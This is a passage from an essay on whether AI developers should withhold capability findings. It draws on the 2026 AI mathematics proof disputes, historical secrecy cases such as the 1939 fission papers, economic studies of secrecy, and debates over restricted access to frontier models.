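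The team found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes documents. One is in a lemma, a minor result used to prove the main theorem. The lemma limits the size of a certain function and its first *m* derivatives. The paper states that *m* + 4 derivatives of another function are enough to set this limit, but the Lean version uses *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker statement. The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure, for which the Lean version proves a different inequality by a different argument. So a mathematician who borrows either step from the paper relies on something the computer has not checked.

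Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This exchange is how organized scepticism is supposed to work, and it was possible only because OpenAI had published both the written proof and the Lean code.

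#### The 722 manuscripts

Later in September, OpenAI said it had many more results, without giving details. It also approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They chose instead to set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One member, Martin Hairer, responded to suspicions about the group's independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), writing that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

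AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI companies release significant results as soon as possible. For each result, the company should name the model and disclose the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, since a list of successes means little without the failures. If no human understands a proof yet, the company should help pay for the work of understanding it.

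AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use, an objection to unequal access as well as to secrecy. OpenAI did not follow that request. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24, OpenAI's research head, Dan Roberts, said that such tests help the company develop better tools and that the proofs are a by-product.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, and followed several of the recommendations. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the release included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power, figures on the problems attempted, and Lean versions of many proofs. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

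Many mathematicians were unhappy anyway. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship (AHM 2026). The Slovak mathematician Richard Kollár asked who would have time to verify so many results when a company could produce hundreds more before anyone had finished checking one. In September, twenty-five other mathematicians had made a related point in an open letter described in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

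Their complaint weakens the simple case for openness, because communalism is supposed to give the community knowledge it can use, and a file that no human understands does not yet do that. But the complaint gives little support to withholding. AGMAI wanted prompt release together with explanation, and some errors came to light after release. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

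#### Yang–Mills

OpenAI treated its next major result differently. The result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks in part for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI's models produced a written proof on 9 September, but the company didn't announce it until 26 October. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had waited until the Lean version was complete because the work was so long and complex. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, reproduced the announcement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

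OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists chaired by David Gross instead of publishing it. The physicists said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They still withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. AGMAI had called for immediate release.

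The committee released everything it held on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they had been reviewing whether the proof was correct and fairly credited earlier work. They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered in Lean was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the text did not properly credit the earlier research it depends on. The committee still favours a short, fixed delay in such cases, but thinks physicists should settle the policy in open discussion.

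Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that a month of secrecy had protected OpenAI's publicity from challenge. The committee had compared its delay with the few days that arXiv, the main server for physics papers, takes to screen submissions. One of Woit's readers answered that arXiv does not advertise a paper's title and abstract while hiding the paper. The reader had a point, because the public had already heard the claim. Woit could not make his own technical objection until the committee released the code. He set it out the next day in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had proved a weaker kind of existence than the prize problem requires. The committee's tests caught real faults, but Hansen's team had found comparable ones in the Navier–Stokes documents by working in the open.

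OpenAI and the committee gave doubts about correctness and credit as their reasons for holding back the Yang–Mills proof. Neither said it was trying to avoid speeding up AI. A delay for the stated reasons ends when the checking is done. When the concern is acceleration, checking can strengthen the case for withholding, since a capability finding that passes every check is the most likely to help rival developers. The Yang–Mills case therefore shows how secrecy affects public claims, but it is not a precedent for withholding findings because they might speed up AI.

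#### Proofs and methods

The mathematics dispute also raised the question of whether it is enough to publish a result without the method behind it. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Woit argued that mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science and explain exactly how they used AI agents to find a proof, including the models, training data and prompts, so that others can use and improve the technique. One reader objected that a computer-checkable proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit answered that he was less concerned with reproducibility than with helping mathematicians understand the new tools.

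The reader was right that a secret method does not stop anyone from checking a theorem. Woit was also right, but he was asking for communalism, the norm that scientists share their findings. Much of what he wanted shared would count as a capability finding, because a technique that makes AI better at mathematics may also make it better at other research. No tool like Lean can check a claim about a training method. Checking that a method halves the cost of training requires training models with it and without it, so secrecy about the method behind a capability finding prevents sceptical testing by others as well as sharing.

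### Do the norms allow an exception for speed?

Scientists already accept limits on openness when publication would harm someone. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, puts the rights of study participants above the search for new knowledge. Researchers therefore withhold participants' names and restrict access to participants' records. But the code also requires researchers to publish their results, so the exception covers some of the data but not the findings.

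In December 2011, the board that advises the United States government on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments in which researchers had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, because the board feared the details could be misused. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full that year.

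A second case shows the harm such an exception can do. In 2013 researchers in California withheld the genetic sequence of what they took to be a new botulinum toxin, because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that a standard antitoxin did neutralise it. The researchers had withheld the sequence partly because of a mistake, which was harder for outsiders to find without the sequence.

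Someone who withholds a capability finding can argue that acceleration hazard belongs with these cases. If faster progress leaves too little time to make advanced AI safe, the harm could be far greater than one person's loss of privacy. It would also result from other people's choices, as when somebody misuses a paper on a virus. Nothing in Merton's norms makes a harm irrelevant because it comes from a field moving faster.

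An exception for findings that speed up AI progress would be broader than the one for dangerous biology. Few biology papers explain how to make a dangerous virus, but nearly every useful capability finding speeds up AI progress to some degree, so the exception could cover most of the research that machine-learning conferences exist to share. The evidence of harm is also weaker. A biosecurity board can ask how a particular virus behaves in ferrets, but nobody has a comparable test for how many months a paper on training efficiency removes from the time available for safety research.

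A developer could narrow the exception by withholding only the few findings with the largest expected effect, or by naming a condition for release, as the California researchers did when they made publication depend on an antitoxin. Anthropic's published sentence on capabilities research includes no such limit or condition.

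## Would withholding findings slow AI progress?

Many critics of withholding think it is futile because another group will soon reach the same finding and publish it. In their view, the group that withheld the finding loses the benefits of publication and delays almost nothing. This objection disputes premise 1 of the argument for withholding, that without publication other developers would lack the finding or get it later.

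The objection relies on independent rediscovery, in which another group reaches a withheld finding through its own work. Merton, the sociologist who described the norm of communalism, argued in the early 1960s that most scientific discoveries are made independently more than once. In December 2013, for example, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a machine learning paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new data such as images. Three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same method a few weeks later, so the field would have lost little time if Kingma and Welling had withheld theirs.

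Such cases can mislead because people notice when two groups publish the same finding, but not when one group withholds a finding that no one else makes for ten years. The two groups in 2013 also arrived at nearly the same time partly because both had read the same published papers, in which other researchers had reported the earlier steps.

### One secret or many

Some objectors also say that openness speeds up progress. LeCun, for example, called for openness so that AI could advance rapidly. If sharing speeds up the field, withholding findings should slow it down. An objector can consistently believe this and also call secrecy futile if the two claims are about different amounts of secrecy. The field may slow very little if one group withholds its findings, even though it would slow a lot if most groups did.

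To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a finding would speed up the whole field by 5 per cent, and another group rediscovers and publishes it after 4 months. If we measure progress in months at the old speed, withholding the finding sets the field back by 5 per cent of 4 months, or about six days. Now suppose there are twenty such findings, their effects add up, and everyone who could publish them withholds them for 24 months. The field then makes 24 months of progress instead of the 48 it would have made at double speed, so withholding the findings sets it back by 24 months.

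Most of the difference between 0.2 and 24 months comes from the number of findings. Twenty findings that each stay secret for 4 months delay the field by 4 months in total. Keeping them secret six times as long raises the delay to 24 months. A company that makes a large share of the field's discoveries could therefore slow the field noticeably on its own by withholding them, even if rivals rediscover each one quickly.

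The calculation overstates the delay in two ways. First, the field moves at double speed once the twenty findings come out, so it reaches later milestones 12 months late, not 24. Second, developers use the findings they withhold. If five companies each make four of the findings and use their own, each company moves 20 per cent faster during the 24 months and makes 28.8 months of progress. The loss is then 19.2 months of progress, not 24.

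How long a withheld finding stays secret depends on how many other groups would publish it, which may be far fewer than the number able to make it. Suppose ten other groups are working on a problem, and each would need 40 months on average to solve it, with the same chance of success in any month. The first of the ten will succeed after 4 months on average. If only one of the ten would publish, the field waits 40 months on average. If two would, it waits 20 months. Even an incomplete agreement to withhold can therefore keep a finding secret much longer, but each group that stays outside the agreement shortens the wait considerably.

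The time it takes to rediscover a withheld finding also depends on how many earlier findings were withheld. A group that has to find five earlier ideas for itself will take longer to reach the sixth, as in the model Bostrom used to explain why secrecy widens the gaps between developers. Rediscovery is quick in a field that publishes nearly everything, so experience from such a field may lead people to underestimate how much secrecy would slow progress if everyone adopted it.

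If one company delays the field by six days by withholding its findings, it also delays new medicines and useful products by about six days. Someone who makes the futility objection therefore can't also blame withholding for a large loss of progress. This doesn't affect the complaints about checking and sharing, which don't depend on how much the field slows down.

Some people who favour restraint accept that the delay would be small. In 2023, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommended in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI companies review findings for catastrophic risk before publishing them. They expected such policies to have little effect on when advanced AI arrives, and thought any delay would at least give safety researchers more time. They were more interested in the race between developers, where even a few months can decide who leads.

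### The fission papers of 1939

In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to withhold a finding. Chemists in Berlin had discovered a few weeks earlier that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Physicists then needed to know whether the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. If it releases more than one on average, they can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

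Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, feared that the German government would build the bomb. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was one of the few that could answer the question, and raised the possibility of not publishing. He said he would cable if physicists in America agreed on secrecy.

Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found that fission does release neutrons and, without waiting, sent a paper to *Nature* on 8 March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate groups at Columbia University, found the same thing within days. They sent their papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication. At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf, acting with Szilard, cabled Paris to propose that everyone delay publication. The French group answered that the idea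 was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. They added that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived.

Joliot-Curie believed in free international exchange between scientists, and his group did not want to lose credit to a rival. After the refusal, the Columbia groups let their own papers appear in mid-April. A week later the French group published an estimate that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons. The correct figure is closer to 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within days of the French estimate, two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

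This history only partly supports the futility objection. Three groups made the same finding in about a month, so no single group could have kept it secret. But few groups were able to make it, and most of those that Szilard's circle approached were willing to delay publication. The attempt failed because one important group refused, which doesn't show that the others would soon have published anyway.

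A later attempt was more successful. In 1940, after war had begun in Europe, American physicists and journal editors set up a voluntary system for withholding papers on fission. To sustain a chain reaction, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Szilard had found that pure graphite would work, and they kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secret mattered, since German officials also thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. Withholding papers also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had disappeared and urged Stalin to start a bomb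 project.

Szilard was worried about misuse hazard, because he had a particular government and a particular weapon in mind. But the neutron measurement was dangerous because capable groups could learn from it that a line of work was worth pursuing, not because it showed them how to design a bomb. Many AI capability findings have the same effect. An agreement to withhold findings would be harder to reach in AI, though. In 1939 the physicists wanted to protect a single result and could write to nearly everyone who could obtain it. AI developers would have to agree about a continuous stream of results, with competitors in several countries, before a war in which they shared an enemy.

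### How long secrets last in AI

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, provide the best recent test in AI. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it used reinforcement learning to train R1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar approach the same week.

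OpenAI's method therefore stayed out of the public literature for about four months, until two groups made it public almost simultaneously. This is strong evidence for the futility objection, but OpenAI had given its rivals some help by announcing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A rival that knows a method works, and roughly what kind of method it is, can avoid many failed experiments. A developer that says nothing about a finding gives fewer clues, although a product built using the finding may still show what is possible.

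Publicity can help imitators even when few technical details are available. Wasil and colleagues judged that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably sped up the spread of similar models, partly by attracting attention and encouraging open-source tools. Ideas also spread when staff and interns change employers. Bostrom considered this an important channel, and withholding papers does not close it.

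The delay was longer for GPT-4, whose architecture and training details OpenAI also withheld in 2023. An open model took more than a year to match its capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The cost of computing power probably explains much of that delay, since a company that knows exactly how to train a model still has to pay for the training. Limits on training may therefore cause longer delays than secrecy about methods.

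Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how far open-weights models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It judged this with a statistical test that resolved uncertain cases in the open model's favour. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

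The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The general estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. It also warns that leading companies don't always release their best models.

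These figures measure how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones, which may be longer or shorter than the time a withheld finding takes to be rediscovered. An open model can match a closed one through a different method, more data, or distillation from the closed model's outputs, while the withheld finding remains secret. Rediscovery can also happen well before the scores match. An open developer may rediscover a method in a few weeks and spend the next few months training and testing a model that uses it, and a closed rival may rediscover it without telling anyone. Four months is therefore a reasonable number to try in a calculation like the one above, but nobody has measured how long AI findings stay secret.

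Several frontier developers already keep methods secret for commercial reasons, so a company that withholds its findings today is not acting entirely alone. This secrecy makes each remaining publication more valuable to the field. But a policy of withholding findings to avoid speeding up AI progress changes nothing when the company would have kept the same finding secret for profit.

### Genes, mice and wartime science

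Economists have studied how much secrecy hinders other researchers by looking at older sciences in which access to knowledge changed suddenly. None of these studies is about AI, and most are about restrictions weaker than complete secrecy.

One case comes from the race to sequence the human genome. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001, and the public Human Genome Project sequenced the same genes again by 2003. In between, Celera controlled the commercial use of 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of those now known. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for data they knew would be free within two years.

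Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined what researchers later did with these genes. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. This was partly because the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them, and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Across her tests, Celera's control reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

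Williams's study weakens the futility objection. Celera's genes were certain to be rediscovered by a public deadline, yet a restriction of two years or less still reduced research for years afterwards. Williams could not rule out that each extra year of control permanently set research back by a full year. In the illustration with invented numbers, too, rediscovery stops the loss from growing, but the field doesn't get the lost time back.

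The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Withholding a method is stricter than charging companies to use it, so it could do more damage. But it could also do less, because a developer who lacks one training method may find another that works nearly as well, while a researcher studying a disease linked to one gene cannot use a different gene. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case genetics as a whole lost less than 20 per cent.

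DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Academics who wanted to use them had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 made access easier by replacing these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

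In *Of Mice and Academics*, a draft of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. Of these, 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described mice that the agreements did not affect. Citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the others. After a short adjustment period, the increase was 22 per cent for the first three years and 43 per cent later. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while citations by scientists who had cited it before rose by only 13 per cent, which could have been chance.

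So openness mainly brought in newcomers, who used the mice in new areas of research. If the same is true of AI, withholding would mostly remove contributions from people outside the companies that already have the method. That could slow progress a good deal if outsiders produce many of the new ideas, but less if progress at the frontier depends on experiments they cannot afford. The mouse papers were already public, so Murray and colleagues measured the effect of making a tool easier to use, not the effect of preventing researchers from learning about it.

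#### The First World War

The First World War cut off access to knowledge more directly. Scientists in the Allied and Central countries lost contact, and a boycott of scientists from the Central powers continued after the fighting stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), found that scientists cited recent foreign research less often and that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less similar. The paper separates the loss of knowledge from the general disruption of war by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home.

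After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Schwarz and his co-authors found that the decline was twice as large for scientists who depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who depended on the top 3 per cent. According to VoxEU, the First World War provides better evidence than ordinary citation records because the best scientists tend to cite each other even when access to one another's work isn't what makes them productive.

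This is the closest of the cases to general secrecy, and it suggests that general secrecy slows a field. It also suggests that a developer could cause much of that slowdown by withholding only its best findings. But the break stopped letters, visits and conferences as well as papers, and scientists on the same side could still share with one another. An AI company that keeps its methods secret usually still lets its researchers read everyone else's papers.

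#### Secret patents

The economist Daniel Gross studied deliberate secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or seeking patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could compare what happened to secret and open inventions.

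Gross found that secrecy orders discouraged inventors from continuing in the affected areas, restricted commercial use and held back later inventions that would have built on the secret ones. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view, which is evidence against the claim that secrets always leak or become obsolete through rediscovery. But these were wartime orders with a legal force that a company's own publication policy cannot match, and the government could still put a secret invention to military use. The orders were meant to keep technology from an enemy, and slower invention at home was a side effect, whereas someone worried about acceleration hazard would withhold findings in order to slow invention.

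### Could secrecy make progress faster?

The studies so far mostly cover what happens after a discovery, but secrecy can also affect how much companies invest in making discoveries. Bostrom described the problem using an argument associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter. If competitors can copy an idea at once, a company earns little from it and has less reason to pay for research. A temporary monopoly makes the idea more expensive to use today but may lead to more ideas later.

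Bostrom thought that openness would leave some incentives for original research. A company may do such research partly to build the skill needed to understand other people's. Copying takes time, so even an openly published idea gives its originator a short lead. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example was a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and can profit from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique. An AI company with large data centres is in a similar position when it publishes a better training method.

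Researchers' desire for credit also affects the pace of progress. Bostrom thought this desire was probably strongest among the most talented young people, so a company that forbids publication may have to accept weaker applicants. Openness also reduces duplicated work, and in a fully open system inventors would not have to negotiate over other people's patents.

These incentives explain why Bostrom expected one developer's openness to speed up the field but was unsure about a rule requiring everyone to be open. Such a rule would help ideas spread but could reduce investment, whereas one developer's openness leaves other companies' profits from secrecy mostly intact. He thought a speed-up was most likely from sharing theoretical work and improvements to methods, a category that includes many capability findings. Even so, he cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which donated research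 can slow growth by crowding out too much commercial research.

His reasoning can be applied in reverse to the example of the twenty secret findings. One developer keeping its findings secret would probably slow the field slightly. If every developer did so, the flow of ideas would be blocked more, but research might also become more profitable and attract more money. The example leaves out this possible increase in funding, so its figure of 24 months could be too high. In an extreme case, general secrecy could even speed up progress.

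The historical evidence on investment is mixed. After Celera entered the race, the public genome project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. Williams did not try to measure this benefit, so her estimate does not show whether Celera delayed genetic research on balance. In the final version of the mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that easier access did not discourage people from creating new mice. But most of the researchers using those mice worked in public institutions, which depend less on profits from their inventions than an AI company does.

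A developer that withholds a training method but sells a model built with it keeps its advantage and can spend the income on further research. If it also refrains from using the method, it loses that income and slows its own work as well as its rivals'. Anthropic's publication policy covers only publication and allows the company to use what it withholds, so the policy would slow other developers more than Anthropic itself.

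## Does withholding concentrate knowledge in a few firms?

Anthropic can keep using the training methods it doesn't publish, while universities and smaller companies have to work without them. Critics object that knowledge of how to build advanced AI therefore becomes concentrated in a few firms. This objection would apply even if secrecy didn't slow AI progress, because fewer people would understand the technology and most of them would work for the companies that sell it.

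### How a gap opens

How far outsiders fall behind depends on how many findings a company makes and how long each one stays secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes ten useful findings a year and that outsiders get each one six months later, through rediscovery or late publication. The gap then stays at about five findings, because old secrets come out as fast as new ones arrive. If the company made twenty findings a year, the gap would double. If it made ten a year and they never came out, the gap would grow by ten findings every year.

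So secrecy makes the gap grow only if secrets last longer than they used to or the company's research speeds up, as it might if AI systems did more of the work.

Companies also keep secrets from one another. If five companies each withhold five findings, a university lacks all 25 and each company lacks 20. Employees who change jobs carry some ideas between companies, which helps the companies keep up with each other but does little for the university.

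When companies withhold research, researchers who want to learn it have a reason to work for them. Schneier, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cites a 2025 estimate, based on nearly seven million papers, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The comparison varies both career stage and citations, so it can't show how much either matters alone, and it doesn't separate secrecy from pay or computing power as a reason to leave. Whatever their reasons, researchers who move stop training students and may no longer be free to publish what they learn.

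A finding can also go unused inside a company that has no need for it. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, gives the example of reduced instruction-set computing, a simpler way to design processors. IBM conceived it in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and spent years developing it with government money. These processors now run practically every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea secret, someone else might have thought of it, but the Berkeley group would have started with less.

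### What AI startups publish

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on how much successful AI startups contribute to the scientific literature. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for questioning whether medical research is reproducible, had earlier coined the term "stealth research" for technology claims that no published study supports. His example was Theranos, a blood-testing startup that turned out to be a fraud.

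Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports on a study of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. The study counted papers from 1998 to 2025 in which a company had led the research, not merely taken part. Of the 317 companies, 166 (52.4 per cent) had none, and only 24 had a paper with more than 200 citations. In 2025 the companies led about 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, roughly 0.1 per cent.

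The top 16 companies produced 59.9 per cent of the papers and received 92 per cent of the citations. OpenAI alone had 39.4 per cent of the citations, and the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii had 26.6 per cent.

These figures show that most of the startups contribute little to the literature, but they are weak evidence that the startups are withholding capability findings. Many AI companies build products on other companies' models and may have no new training method to hide. The citation figures are an even weaker argument against withholding, because they measure the use of knowledge that companies did share. OpenAI's large share means other researchers have drawn heavily on its papers, including papers from before it became secretive. A company that made important discoveries and published none would not appear in the citation figures.

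Counting papers also misses much of what AI companies release. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on its own website, and developers often describe their models in blog posts and technical reports that never go to a journal or conference. Some of these contain substantial research, though others mostly advertise a product. The team acknowledged that it could not count research that companies circulated only internally or published without disclosing the affiliation.

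The sample also leaves out the large established companies that have done much of the field's best-known research. Google's DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Only Meta and the rest of Google had a larger share. A study of startups therefore can't show whether industry as a whole has become less open.

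In the preprint, which had not been peer-reviewed when Herald Business reported on it, the correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Investors apparently don't reward startups for publishing, so withholding findings should do little to hurt a startup's valuation, though publishing may still help it recruit. Of the 1,988 company authors the team identified, 38 per cent also held a post at a university or research institution, so some knowledge may reach universities through them.

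### What the largest developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored major AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. The indicators cover what a company reveals about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

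Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. The team added new indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several others harder to meet. It also added companies it had not scored before, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, was also partly due to a change in method, because in 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and many included information they had never made public.

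But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Changes to the indicators could explain the small drops more easily than the large ones.

The index is a poor measure of whether companies share capability findings. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although it is not a frontier developer. DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1, but the index groups it with two other influential developers of open models, and the three averaged only 30. A company can publish an important training method and still score badly because it discloses little about its data. Full disclosure of data and energy use, meanwhile, may do little to help rivals build a better model.

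The best evidence about findings themselves comes from current and former scientists at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven of them, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, says that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the embargo applied to work the company considered strategic. A current researcher at the laboratory doubted that it would release the 2017 transformer paper so freely today.

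A six-month embargo is longer than the roughly four months that OpenAI's method for training reasoning models stayed out of the public literature. If DeepMind had discovered that method first and embargoed it, other groups might have published it before DeepMind did. Under such an embargo, the company always has some recent findings that it hasn't shared, and refusing to publish at all could keep some of them private much longer.

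Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that Google DeepMind also held back papers that would have helped outsiders judge existing models, including work showing that Google's models performed worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The risk of speeding up AI progress is little reason to withhold an unfavourable comparison. Withholding such results leaves outsiders knowing less about which systems work, even if they would have learned nothing from them about how to build one.

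DeepMind defended the changes, saying that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and mainly benefits biology. A broad policy of secrecy could have kept it from biologists, but a policy of withholding only findings that make AI more capable would not obviously have done so.

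### Models that outsiders cannot use

A researcher who knows everything in the literature may still lack the best tools for using it. Access to those tools became more important as AI systems became useful for research. In June 2026, Anthropic let only a small group of trusted partners test Mythos 5, while the public got the more restricted Fable 5. OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

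Estimates of the advantage vary widely. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic employees informally guessed that Mythos had made their research about four times faster. It attributes a lower estimate, 1.55 times, to Greenblatt. The post adds that Mythos's own contribution may be modest, because Anthropic could have used its older model, Opus 4.8, for much of the same work. A company's advantage over outsiders comes from the difference between its internal model and the best model they can use.

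Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 widened that difference for people who build AI. The company estimated that the filters would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but few users work on frontier development, so that share could include many of those who do. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard's criticism that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. Howard concluded that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. His argument applies equally to a secret training method that its owner continues to use.

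Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, objected on behalf of science as well as outsiders in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. He rejected the idea that a few companies with the best models could sustain scientific progress by themselves.

Lambert argued that science advances when many independent researchers test one another's ideas, and that "you cannot have science advance only within a monolith." He wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the filters, after checking who they were. That would make access to tools more equal, but Anthropic would still choose who got them, and the researchers would still not know its unpublished methods.

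Others pointed out that AI companies owe much to published research. *Open platforms beat power plays*, by a former member of Google Brain, accepts Fable's restrictions on hacking and biological weapons but objects to those on building competing language models, because Anthropic itself benefited greatly from open research.

Researchers who depend on a company's model can also lose access suddenly. Days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for foreigners, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Sherwood News reported that officials cited national security and evidence that users might get around Fable's restrictions. Their stated concern was closer to misuse than to acceleration, but scientists who relied on the models still lost access. Researchers who have downloaded an open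 model's weights can keep running their copy, a benefit that published methods alone do not provide.

### Rivalry, money and secrecy

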